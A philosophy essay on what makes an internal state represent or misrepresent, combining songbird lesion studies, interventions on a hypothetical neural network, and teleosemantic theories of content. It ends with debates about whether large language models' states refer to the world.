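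The result for Q is less secure than the result for R. Harding warns in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that back-up mechanisms can hide the effect of an intervention. Perhaps Q and some third state both feed into R, and either alone is enough. Removing Q would then change nothing, even though the network normally relies on it. The builders can check by removing Q together with any likely back-up, or by tracing Q's connections forward. If they find no route by which Q affects the output, they can conclude that Q is informative but unused.

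### Swapping in a state from another recording

Almost any serious damage lowers a score, so a drop to 50% is rather unspecific evidence. A swap makes a sharper prediction. The builders run the network on an A recording but replace R's value with the one it had for a B recording. If the later layers get the song type from R, the network should now answer "B", despite everything else it has computed from the A recording. (Swaps of this kind are also the main tool of causal abstraction, which compares a whole network with a simpler model of what it computes.)

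Harding points out two assumptions behind this method. The first is that the two inputs differ only in the property of interest. R has just two settings, but a real layer may have hundreds of units, and swapping all of them also transfers any information they carry about the second recording's tempo, background noise or opening note.

The other assumption is that the state was right about the recording it came from. Suppose the builders take R's value from one of the 20 B recordings that activate it. They will record that they inserted the state for type B, but they have replaced one active R with another, so the answer stays "A". If they choose B recordings at random, a fifth of the swaps will fail in this way. They could exclude those 20 recordings, but only by assuming that R was wrong about them, which is part of what they want to find out.

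Something similar to a swap is possible in animals. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate particular neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and the mouse behaved as if it had seen something that wasn't there. In people, electrically stimulating areas that respond to faces can produce an illusory face on top of whatever the person is looking at. Experiments like these show that the activity is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas removing the activity could only show that the behaviour needs it. They also bear on whether a state can function without its usual stimulus.

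### Lesions and the singing problem

Most of the evidence on whether songbirds use this information comes from lesion studies, in which researchers destroy a small region of the brain. HVC is an obvious target, because Prather and colleagues found their categorical neurons there. But HVC also produces the motor pattern for song. If a sparrow with an HVC lesion stopped matching his neighbour, he might have lost the category state, or he might only have lost the ability to sing the reply.

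Eliot Brenowitz avoided this problem in 1991 by testing female canaries, which respond to an attractive song with a courtship posture. After he lesioned HVC, the females displayed to another species' song as well as to canary song. Singing plays no part in that response, so the loss of a singing ability can't explain the result. Still, a female that displays to both songs may have stopped distinguishing them, or she may distinguish them as well as before but be less choosy.

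Gentner (2000), in *Individual vocal recognition and the effect of partial lesions to HVc*, used operant conditioning, in which a bird learns a particular response to each sound. Adult starlings of both sexes learned to recognise the songs of several males. The starlings failed to recognise the same males singing unfamiliar phrases, so they had apparently learned the phrases and not the singers' voices. Gentner then destroyed part of the starlings' HVC on both sides of the brain. The males among them sang less afterwards, but the birds recognised the songs as well as before.

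When Gentner reversed which response went with which song, however, birds with larger lesions did worse at first and learned the new rule more slowly. A hearing deficit doesn't explain this, since the birds had just shown that they could distinguish the songs. Gentner suggests that HVC helps to associate a song with "some referent", but in this task the birds were learning to associate songs with new responses, which is a much weaker relation than reference in the philosopher's sense.

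*Lesions to Caudomedial Nidopallium Impair Individual Vocal Recognition in the Zebra Finch* (Yu, Wood and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that compared HVC with NCM, a region that processes sound and has no direct role in singing. The design separates remembering a song from singing one. A finch pecked a key to start a six-second recording. If the singer was one of the rewarded birds, the finch got seed after waiting to the end. If not, it got nothing, and it could peck again to skip to the next recording. Only a fifth of the trials offered a reward, so a finch could get seed sooner by recognising the unrewarded singers and skipping them.

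Yu and colleagues scored the finches by an *odds ratio*:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)],

where p is the share of unrewarded recordings that the bird skips and q is the share of rewarded ones. A bird that can't tell the singers apart scores 1. A bird that skips 80% of the unrewarded recordings and 20% of the rewarded ones scores 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16. The finches learned up to 16 singers before surgery. There were ten different recordings of each singer, so a bird couldn't get by on the length or background noise of one file. After surgery, Yu and colleagues tested the birds on the singers they knew and then on a new set.

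Ten finches had NCM lesions, seven had HVC lesions and four served as controls. The NCM lesions impaired the birds' memory for familiar singers. The HVC lesions had no apparent effect on that memory or on learning the new singers, although seven birds are too few to rule out a small effect.

Other lesion studies found that damage to the song system does make some discriminations harder to learn. *Left-side dominance for song discrimination in Bengalese finches* describes twelve males that learned to distinguish a Bengalese finch song from a zebra finch song. Four had lesions to the left HVC, four had lesions to the right HVC and four had no surgery. The left side was dominant for distinguishing the songs, as it is for singing. In *Conspecific and Heterospecific Song Discrimination in Male Zebra Finches with Lesions*, Scharff, Nottebohm and Cynx (1998) studied a group of forebrain regions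 that adult males can lose and still sing normally. Males with lesions there took significantly more trials to learn a discrimination involving their own song. Their difficulty with other zebra finch songs was not statistically significant.

These results make it less likely that a bird uses the neurons Prather studied to recognise others by ear. For that task, HVC seems closer to Q than to R. But none of these experiments tested song-type matching, in which a bird has to relate what he hears to one of his own songs. The lesions in Scharff and colleagues' study included Area X, the part of the striatum that receives HVC's output, and the clearest deficit involved the bird's own song. So a bird may use the categorical neurons to compare a rival's song with his own repertoire, but not when he only needs to know who is singing.

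A lesion also affects more than a single category state. Baker and colleagues note that brain interventions often affect whole regions, so they seldom isolate the cells of interest. In Prather's birds, the categorical neurons were mixed with interneurons that mostly did not respond categorically, and a lesion destroys both. Researchers can sometimes infer what information an animal uses without surgery, by changing the stimulus. Frogs reportedly strike at cardboard shapes that move like worms much as they strike at worms. This suggests that the strike depends only on features the shapes share with worms, provided the frog's brain works normally in such an odd setting.

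### From criteria to interventions

Harding's main contribution is to turn each of the three criteria for representation (*information*, *use* and *misrepresentation*) into an experiment on a language model. Nobody can directly observe what the later layers extract from a pattern of activations, so the experiments use a probe that succeeds on new inputs as a stand-in for those layers.

| Criterion | What the experimenter does | Result that meets the criterion |
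|---|---|---|
| Information | Trains a probe on the state | The probe succeeds on new inputs |
| Use | Makes probes less certain about the property | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Moves the probes' answers towards the true label | The output improves in the expected way |

Let h be the state that an input produces, g a probe for the property and a the intervention. For the second criterion, Harding requires that

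H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is the entropy of the probe's answer. In words, the probe should be less certain after the intervention than before. This should hold for every probe that might plausibly resemble the later layers, or the network could still recover the property in a way that the experimenter didn't consider.

By this definition, holding R inactive isn't an ablation. The probe assigns 82% probability to type A when R is active and 89% to type B when R is inactive. Holding R inactive therefore changes the probe's answer from A to B and raises its confidence. The definition would require setting R somewhere between active and inactive, at a value that leaves the probe's output uncertain.

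Harding adds a *control* condition. The intervention should leave other properties alone, so a probe for any of them should give nearly the same answer before and after. Otherwise the output might change because the experimenter disturbed something else. Harding's example is a model that has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Suppose it gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs close to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also change the output, but it would have nothing to do with number.

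No experimenter can meet the control condition exactly, because there are too many properties to check. One common ablation method is to train a linear probe, delete the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeat until linear probes fail. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, and that the deletion can damage information about other properties. Sometimes two properties are so closely linked that nobody can change one without changing the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which of them the state represents.

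The test for misrepresentation is to correct the model's internal state. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the state so that probes classify the word as a noun, and she changes as little else as possible. If the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original state misrepresented the word.

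To run this test on R, the builders switch R off for the 20 B recordings that activate it. The network now labels them "B", and its overall score rises from 85% to 95%. By Harding's test, R misrepresented those 20 recordings.

But suppose, as before, that a short note opens all the recordings that activate R and only five others, all of type A. If we treat the network's task as sorting recordings by their opening note, its score starts at 97.5% and falls to 87.5% when we switch R off for the 20 B recordings. The same intervention corrects errors if we instead treat the task as sorting recordings by type.

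Harding stipulates the task, deliberately setting aside whether the model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation, and says that the criteria do little to determine content. The criteria can help explain why a model fails at a task that people care about. Testing for reference without an interpreter requires some further reason to choose one task over the other.

### Faces, sockets and levels of use

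The same dependence on the task appears when neuroscientists study errors in perception. Baker and colleagues sort researchers' talk about representation into three levels. Level 1 requires only covariation. Level 2 requires that the information be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Level 3 requires that the state actually affect behaviour or some later part of the system. The levels suit different research projects, and Baker and colleagues don't rank them. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they think about representation at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody said the reverse.

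People often see a face in an electrical socket. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do for the sake of argument, that the brain's face area responds to such objects exactly as it does to faces. (The study from which they take their pictures found differences in the responses.) At Level 1, the area represents "face or face-like object", so its response to the socket is correct. At Level 2, we can add that the system's goal is to find other people. Sockets don't help with that goal, so the response counts as a misrepresentation.

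The format of the information can also cause errors. The full pattern of activity might differ between faces and sockets, but in a way too complicated for the next stage of processing to detect. If that stage can only apply a linear rule, even the best rule will classify some sockets as faces. Those cases count as errors only if we already assume that the rule's job is to separate faces from sockets. If its job were to detect an oval with two dark spots, it would be doing well.

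At Level 3, an experimenter can trace a specific error to a specific internal state. When someone grasps at empty air, some state has probably had the effect it would have had if an object had been there. This helps to find the cause of the failure, once we agree that the person was reaching for something. It is less helpful with the frog, where people disagree about whether the state means food or small moving things. A stroke or a hallucinated worm can disrupt the frog's strike, but only the hallucination does so through what the state is about. Baker and colleagues conclude that evidence of a causal effect isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

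### Dretske on learning

Dretske tried to find the missing standard in the system's history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes two causes of an animal's movement. The *triggering cause* is what set off the movement on this occasion, and the *structuring cause* is what made that sort of event set off that sort of movement in this animal.

Imagine a young sparrow whose B-state occurs when a neighbour sings B but doesn't yet lead to any particular reply. Sometimes he happens to sing his own B while the state is present, and the neighbour backs off. Each success strengthens the connection between the state and the song, until the state reliably makes him sing B. The state is then a triggering cause of his reply. The structuring cause is that the state indicated B songs while the connection was forming. If the state had occurred at random, singing B after it would have worked no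 better than at other times, and no connection would have formed.

In Dretske's terms, learning has *recruited* the state to cause the song because of what the state indicates. He holds that this gives the state the function of indicating B songs. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, so if some other sound later activates the B-state, the state misrepresents that sound.

On Dretske's account, it isn't enough for a state to covary with something; what the state indicates must also help explain the system's behaviour. Testing this takes more than ablations and swaps, which show only what a state does now. The builders could copy the network, reset the layers after R and retrain them while shuffling R's values among the recordings. In the original, training strengthened the connection from R to "A" because R was active mostly for A recordings. In the copy, R would be unrelated to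 the labels, so no useful connection should form. If one formed anyway, what R indicated would not explain why the network uses it.

### A thermostat passes the tests

The philosopher William Ramsey doubts that recruitment turns a state into a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that a theory has to explain how a state's role in the system makes it a representation. He calls this role the state's job description. In his view, a state that one condition reliably causes, and that then causes something else, is only a relay.

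A simple thermostat contains a strip made of two metals. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch and turns on the heating. Somebody put the strip there because its bend depends on the temperature. Yet we can explain everything the strip does by saying that cold bends it and the bend closes the switch. On Ramsey's view, a state that learning has recruited may be no different. Its history explains how it came to be in the circuit, but it may still act only as a relay.

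The thermostat also does well on the experimental tests. If someone holds the strip straight, the heating never comes on, and if they bend it in a warm room, the heating runs. If a lamp warms the strip in a cold room, the heating stays off, and bending the strip back to its correct position improves the result. So if the task is to keep the room warm, the strip carries information, the system uses it, and the strip can misrepresent. Someone could accept this and say that thermostats have very simple representations, but anyone who thinks the strip refers to nothing needs a test that the strip fails.

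Like the strip, R has two settings and one effect. The sparrow's B-state may be harder to describe in this way. In the disputes that Beecher describes, the listener can answer B in several ways, so the B-state doesn't lead to a fixed reply. But a relay can be connected to several switches, and a flexible response might only mean that other states also affect the outcome.

### Poldrack's reply for networks

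Poldrack argues that brains and artificial networks meet Ramsey's challenge. He agrees that a reliable response isn't enough for representation. Some pancreatic cells respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that these cells represent blood sugar the way the brain represents things. His argument is about how the states of a whole network are organised.

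Poldrack begins with the number of possible images. A greyscale photograph of his cat in a hat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades. Two pixels allow 65,536 combinations, and each further pixel multiplies that number by 256. No system could learn to recognise cats by storing a separate answer for every image. Yet networks with only tens of millions of adjustable parameters recognise photographs they have never processed. Poldrack concludes that they must exploit the structure of the visible world, for example that a cat is still the same cat if the picture shifts by three pixels. Such a network maps many images of one object to nearby internal states, so the relations among its states reflect relations among things.

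He supports this by comparing artificial networks with monkeys' brains. In networks trained only to label pictures, the early layers best predict activity in a monkey's early visual areas, and the later layers best predict activity in the later areas. Researchers also used a network to generate artificial images that made individual neurons in one visual area fire far more than any available natural image did.

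This is a good reply to the claim that everything inside a network is a relay like the thermostat's strip, but it applies to a layer of many related states, not to R on its own. The network's organisation is similar to that of monkeys, but it could still be as idle as Q. To test whether the network uses this organisation, the builders could move a layer's state step by step from one category's region to another's and check whether the output changes as expected from the intermediate states.

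Poldrack also offers an answer to the disjunction problem. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so that a network labels it a gibbon, though people see no difference. The alteration moves the network's internal state into the region that gibbons normally occupy. The problem is that this state might mean "gibbon, or panda altered in this way", which would make the label correct. Poldrack replies that we know exactly what the network's training optimised, because its designers wrote it down. The aim was to reduce errors in classifying objects, and by that aim, labelling a panda "gibbon" is certainly an error.

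That settles whether the output was wrong by the designers' standard, but not what the internal state refers to. The state might respond to a texture that gibbon photographs share with the altered panda, in which case it could be right about the texture while the label is wrong about the animal. Applying the written aim also means comparing the network's outputs with labels that people supplied, so the standard may still depend on their interpretation. The sparrow has no written aim to use as a standard.

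Interventions on R can't fill this gap, however precise they are. They can show that the network uses R and not Q, which measuring covariation can't. But when the builders switch R on by hand, the later layers receive the same signal whether R is about type A songs, short opening notes or whatever activates it. All three hypotheses predict the same output, and so does the hypothesis that R is only an instruction to answer "A".

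## Taking the standard of error from selection and training

The network's builders still have no standard for telling whether R is mistaken about the 20 B recordings that activate it. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that base this standard on a state's history. On these theories, what a state refers to depends on its function, and its function depends on which effects of its earlier occurrences led evolution, learning or training to keep it.

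### How a history makes error possible

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping kept ancestral animals alive, which helps explain why animals have hearts now. The noise doesn't help explain this, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. Philosophers call this the *etiological* account of function because it defines a thing's function by its causal history. On this account, a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

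Teleosemantics extends this to internal states. Suppose a state occurs in an animal, and another part of the animal responds to it in a way that helps only when some condition holds in the world. If the response helps often enough, the state and the response both persist, and the state acquires the function of occurring when that condition holds. If the state occurs when the condition does not hold, it misrepresents.

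Defenders of the theory say that words like "function" and "failure" only describe the past, although they sound like value judgements, which someone would have to make. A heart that stops is no longer doing what kept hearts in existence, and this would be true even if nobody had ever wanted a heart to pump.

### Evolution, learning and gradient training

The philosopher Karen Neander's 1991 definition of function covers natural selection. An organ's function is what earlier organs of its type did that helped ancestors survive and reproduce, causing selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A sparrow's B-state can't get a function directly in this way, because song types differ between neighbourhoods and so his ancestors had no state for this particular song.

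Learning can supply a function instead, as in Dretske's account, where success strengthens the connection between the B-state and the reply. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, a state can also derive its function from the function of the mechanism that produces it. For example, evolution may have given sparrows a learning mechanism whose function is to produce states that match the local songs. The difference matters for a young male who has learned B but never used it in a dispute. If functions come only from his own rewarded replies, his B-state has none yet and can't be wrong, but if it derives its function from the mechanism, it can be wrong the first time it occurs.

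A trait can also lose a function. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. Some philosophers therefore assign functions based only on recent selection, including selection that just removes harmful mutations.

Gradient training, the usual way to train a network, differs from both evolution and reward learning. No population of rival networks competes, and the network doesn't have to try a response to find out whether it pays. After each recording, a procedure calculates how a slight change in each connection would have changed the error, and shifts every connection in the direction that makes the error smaller. Let w be the strength of the connection from R to the output "A". With a standard way of scoring errors, each recording changes w by

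Δw = η (y − p) r,

where r is 1 if R is active and 0 if it isn't, y is 1 if the label is "A" and 0 if it is "B", p is the probability that the network gave to "A", and η is a small number that sets the pace of learning.

Suppose that 200 training recordings activate R just as the test recordings did, so that R is active for 90 A songs and 20 B songs. The other 90 recordings do not change w, because r is 0. If p starts at 0.5, each of the 90 A songs raises w by 0.5η and each of the 20 B songs lowers it by 0.5η, for a net gain of 35η. The gain shrinks as p rises and reaches zero when 90(1 − p) = 20p, at p ≈ 0.82.

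One could object that this isn't selection, since the procedure computes an improvement instead of choosing among actual variants. The philosopher Justin Garson would broaden selection to cover anything a process retains in preference to something else, even if nothing reproduces. The formula seems to meet that definition, because it strengthens the connection only while the gains outweigh the losses.

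The same reasoning applies to Q, which carried more information about song type than R but had no effect on the output. If no path ever led from Q to the output, changing Q could never have changed the error, so training did nothing to keep it. Q would then be like the noise of the heart. But if the later layers used Q early in training and stopped when R replaced it, Q is closer to the penguin's flipper. The builders would need the training record to find out which it is.

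### Reconstructing the occasions that paid off

Millikan's theory gives a tester a way to use such a record. She treats every representation as a message between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which acts on it. Evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a system that controls movement.

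According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we find a message's content by looking at the past occasions on which the consumer's response helped keep consumers of that kind in existence. Then we ask which correspondence between the messages and the world helps explain those successes. Diving saved beavers when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so a splash means danger there and then. The correspondence has to be systematic, so a splash at another place or time means danger at that place or time. Millikan calls such a rule a *mapping*. She calls the conditions under which the consumer historically succeeded *Normal* conditions, with a capital N because they need not be usual.

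Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, states much the same procedure as a schema. A consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and it responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E.

For example, suppose a young male sparrow learns song B from an older neighbour. His B-state occurs when he hears the neighbour sing B, and later when he hears himself sing something close to it. The circuits that shape his singing keep the version that triggered this state. Once he holds a territory, other circuits use the same state to select his reply to a rival.

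| | Sparrow learning from a tutor | Sparrow facing a rival | Invented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | B-state | B-state | R active |
| Consumer | Circuits that shape his song | Circuits that choose his reply | Layers after R |
| Response | Keep the version just sung | Sing his own B | Output "A" |
| End | An accurate copy of the tutor's song | The rival backs off without a fight | A smaller error |
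| Condition that explains success | The sound just heard has B's pattern | A rival nearby has just sung B | The recording is of type A, or its label is "A" |

The two sparrow columns differ on whether the state is correct in the hidden loudspeaker case. It is correct if its content comes from the tutoring, because a loudspeaker can produce B's pattern, but false if its content comes from the disputes, because no rival is there to back off. Teleosemantics is compatible with one state having different contents for different consumers, and Papineau expects contents to vary with how an organism's components fit together.

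But the verdict also depends on how we describe a consumer's end. Papineau says that a component's *specific* function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's, for example, is to pump blood rather than to keep the animal alive. The reply circuit's specific function might then be only to answer with the same song type. That reply would succeed whenever a B song had just sounded, even from a loudspeaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement about whether appeals to specific functions settle what a state is about. A tester could at least find out what the learning depended on. If young males keep matching loudspeakers that never retreat as readily as they match live birds that do, the rival's retreat probably isn't what maintains the connection.

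The network's history is easier to interpret. Suppose that the training recordings had short opening notes in the same proportions as the test set, so that a short note opened every recording that activated R. Neither the note nor the condition "whatever activates R" can explain why 90 of those activations strengthened the connection and 20 weakened it, since both were present every time. The difference is explained by whether the song was of type A. The 20 activations are therefore errors by a standard that the builders didn't choose after the fact, which no measure of covariation and no swap could establish. Whether the condition is "of type A" or "labelled 'A'" remains open, because the two always coincided in training.

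Other conditions also held on every successful occasion. The sparrow had oxygen and the computer had electricity, but presumably R doesn't refer to electricity. The usual answer is that only conditions specific to R count, and the computer also had electricity when R was inactive. Neander raised a harder version of the problem. Matching a rival's song helps the sparrow only if no hawk is listening, so perhaps the B-state means "a rival has sung B and there is no hawk nearby". Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer had the function of making states that fit it. That requires some sensitivity to signs of the extra condition, and a rival's song gives no information about hawks.

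Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, are a harder case for a theory that bases a state's content on its consumers. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because of the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk happily into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the result, and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. That distinction is reasonable for explaining why a trait spread, but less helpful for explaining why this kimu walked towards the flag. The same doubt applies to the content "a rival is there" when a sparrow keeps answering a loudspeaker.

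Millikan's theory also allows for the suggestion that the B-state is an instruction. She uses the term *pushmi-pullyu* representation for a state that both describes and directs. The B-state could mean both "a rival has sung B" and "sing B". It could then be false as a description even when the sparrow carries out the instruction.

### Shea on the correlations that explain success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea drops the division into producer and consumer, which is hard to draw in a brain or a network where everything connects to everything else. He starts from what the whole system achieves. An outcome is a *task function* if some process has stabilised it and the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival.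 Internal states then get their contents from whichever of their relations to the world explain how the system achieves those outcomes. The relation is often a correlation, but it can also be a similarity of structure, as when distances between internal states mirror distances between places.

This is a better use of the measurements in bits, because we now look for the correlation that explains success rather than the strongest one. R covaries more closely with the opening note than with song type. To see which matters, the builders could synthesise recordings in which short opening notes are equally common in A and B songs. If R kept following the note, the network would label about half the recordings correctly, no better than chance. If, on the original recordings, R instead picked out the same 90 A songs and 20 B songs by tempo and ignored the notes, the network would still score 85%.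 Its success therefore depends on R's correlation with type, and the correlation with the note helps only to the extent that the note correlates with type.

Harding had to stipulate a task before an intervention could expose an error. In Shea's account, the stabilising process supplies the task. That process rewarded this network for sorting by type and never for sorting by opening note.

Shea's conditions also exclude some simple devices. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't produce the outcome robustly, so nothing in it counts as a representation. By the same reasoning, neither does the strip in an ordinary thermostat, since temperature is the only input that makes it switch on the heating. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the plant also closes its flowers in response to light, its behaviour is minimally robust. The same would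 presumably be true of a thermostat with a light sensor. Some critics think these requirements are too weak, and it seems odd that adding a second sensor should turn a relay into a representation.

### Frequent false alarms and lucky successes

If truth depends on function, one would expect true states to be useful and false ones useless. Critics object that evolution rewards success whether or not the states behind it are true. Papineau replies with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes, without claiming it is so, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. Selection could favour a call that is nearly always wrong, because a false alarm only makes a monkey look up, while a missed eagle may kill it. But looking up at a cloud brings no benefit. The benefits that kept the call in existence all came when there was an eagle,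 so it means "eagle". Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most die without doing so.

A false state can also lead to success by luck. Papineau's monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief hasn't served its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to the water in the stream. Likewise, a sparrow's reply to a loudspeaker may drive away a rival that was sitting silently in the next bush. The reply has then worked, although no rival sang B.

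The philosopher John Haugeland argued that biological functions can't make sense of an error that a whole species shares. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, retell his example. Birds live among butterflies, some of which are poisonous, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved a detector for yellow that stops them attacking. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also sets it off, though butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. According to Haugeland, we can't say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because the detector works this way in every normal bird.

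The case resembles that of R's 20 B recordings, which activate R whenever the network is working normally. Haugeland is probably right that nothing in the birds' history favours "yellow" over "yellow or striped red and green", but a theory like Millikan's doesn't need it to. Refusing a butterfly helped only when the butterfly was poisonous, so the state means something like "poisonous". It is false of the striped butterflies, even if every bird in the species makes the mistake, and of any yellow butterfly that is safe to eat. Haugeland himself holds that an agent capable of representing must be committed to the consistency of things and must have other ways of checking their colour. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself depend on functions.

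### A duplicate without a history

The best-known objection to these theories comes from a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. By coincidence, particles in a swamp collide and form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson would have talked, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the etiological account no part of him has a function. His thoughts are therefore about nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

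R has a swamp twin too, because a random number generator could in principle print out every connection strength in the trained network. The two networks would produce the same confusion table and respond identically to every ablation and swap, but the trained network would misrepresent 20 B recordings, while its twin would represent nothing. An ordinary copy of the network's file isn't a swamp twin, because its connection strengths result from the original training.

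Neander and Millikan say that the intuition about Swampman is wrong. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without a history of selection, so we habitually infer functions from appearances, and this habit misleads us in a case that never happens. They compare their claim with the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could imagine water with a different make-up, but it wasn't a real possibility. Some of the intuition's appeal comes from consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that seeming is about something. Defenders of Neander and Millikan's view then have to deny either that an exact duplicate must be conscious or that conscious experience must be about something.

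Papineau treats teleosemantics as a claim about the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with real thoughts is no counterexample. Critics doubt that one can grant this possibility and still claim to have explained what representing is. Others give up the dependence on history. Bence Nanay counts something as a trait's function if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's traits have functions from the start. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that Swampman's thoughts still make most sense as optimised to fit the world, much as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. This keeps the intuition that Swampman has thoughts, but if "make most sense" means making sense to an observer, it brings back the constitutive interpreter. Shea's theory softens the result less. He counts an outcome's contribution to the system's survival, so Swampman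 would begin to acquire contents after staying alive for a while.

The accident is too unlikely to matter to someone testing birds and networks. The awkward consequence is that even a thorough examination of a system as it is now could not establish what its states refer to. Two sparrows might behave identically, yet their B-states would be about different things if one had learned to match among live rivals and the other among loudspeakers that fell silent whenever he matched them. This is a reason to keep training records, and it may also be a reason to doubt that reference, understood this way, explains much about what a system will do next.

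### Whether selection gives content or only direction

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept nearly all of the biology but deny that it is enough to give an inner state content. According to Mann and Pain, Hutto and Myin agree that an inner state can depend reliably on some feature of the world, have certain effects, and exist because of both. They call the resulting directedness *Ur-intentionality*. A state with this directedness has the function of guiding responses to things, but to have content it would also need the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". They argue that only creatures with social practices of making claims have states that do this. On their view, the sparrow's B-state is directed at B songs and can fail, but it is never false.

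One of their arguments is that teleosemantics has only two ingredients, correlation and function. Adding a function to a correlation gives a state that is supposed to correlate with something, and they don't see how that could produce a truth condition. Mann and Pain concede that some versions of the theory, such as Dretske's, are open to this objection, but they deny that it applies to Millikan's, citing the distinction biologists draw between cues and signals. The position of the Pole Star is a cue. It corresponds to the direction of north, and travellers can exploit this, but nothing arranged it for them. If a traveller misreads it, the error is the traveller's, since the star can't be false. A signal exists to be used, because its production and the response to it developed together. The receiver's response fixes which state of affairs the signal is supposed to match, so this correspondence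 can fail on a given occasion, whereas a natural correlation is only a statistical fact.

Gradient training fits this description rather well. It adjusts both the later layers and the connections leading into R, and in a real network the direction in which it adjusts those connections depends on how the later layers already use R. So the producer and consumer develop to suit each other. By the same standard, Q is at most a cue.

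Mann and Pain add that a signal can be true by accident. If an internal fault makes a sparrow's B-state fire just as a rival sings B, the state is correct even though its producer wasn't working properly. A theory that required a correct state to have the right cause would wrongly class this one as an error.

Hutto and Myin also require that a state represent its object under a particular description. Someone can believe that the Morning Star is bright and doubt that the Evening Star is, though both are Venus, and selection doesn't distinguish between descriptions of the same thing. Mann and Pain reply that a theory of reference needn't meet this requirement, since Millikan can handle such puzzles without such descriptions. That seems right for the present question, which depends on whether the sparrow's state can be wrong about a song. The state could be wrong even if he doesn't think of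 the song in any particular way.

Mann and Pain suspect that, without that requirement, the dispute is largely verbal, because both sides describe the same parts with the same functions and one side declines to say "false". But there may be more to the dispute than that. By their own account, automatic headlights respond to a signal designed to correspond to the level of light. If that is enough for truth and falsity, headlights have truth conditions, and so does the thermostat's strip. Anyone who shares Ramsey's suspicion that the strip is only a relay will think that Hutto and Myin have noticed a real difference, even if they have drawn the line in the wrong place.

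### Songs or labels, facts or raters

The builders' record ruled out all but two conditions, "of type A" and "labelled 'A'". These would differ if the labeller had misheard a rare variant of B as A. Training would then have strengthened R's connection to "A" on those recordings too. Philosophers disagree about the same problem, on a much larger scale, in large language models, which learn by predicting the next word or piece of a word in human text.

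Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give such models states that refer to things in the world. The published version (2026) states two conditions. A state must stand in the right informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. On the first condition, they point out that people living in the world wrote the training text, and that most of us have likewise learned about enriched uranium only from what others say.

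The historical condition is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next word concerns only text. Here Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning with human feedback. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rank highly. Whether an answer is true depends on how things are, so they think this training gives the model a function that involves the world. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a narrow domain. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it improves the predictions.

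*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts the informational links and says the real difficulty is whether functions gained in this way are directed at things in the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (ICML 2026) concludes that they mostly aren't. It argues that a language model's states represent statistics about which words occur together before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to find food and escape danger, whereas a language model's history is linked to the world through human raters.

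In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a related result by applying a consumer-based theory to one algorithm in detail. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, embeddings have content, but it is about language.

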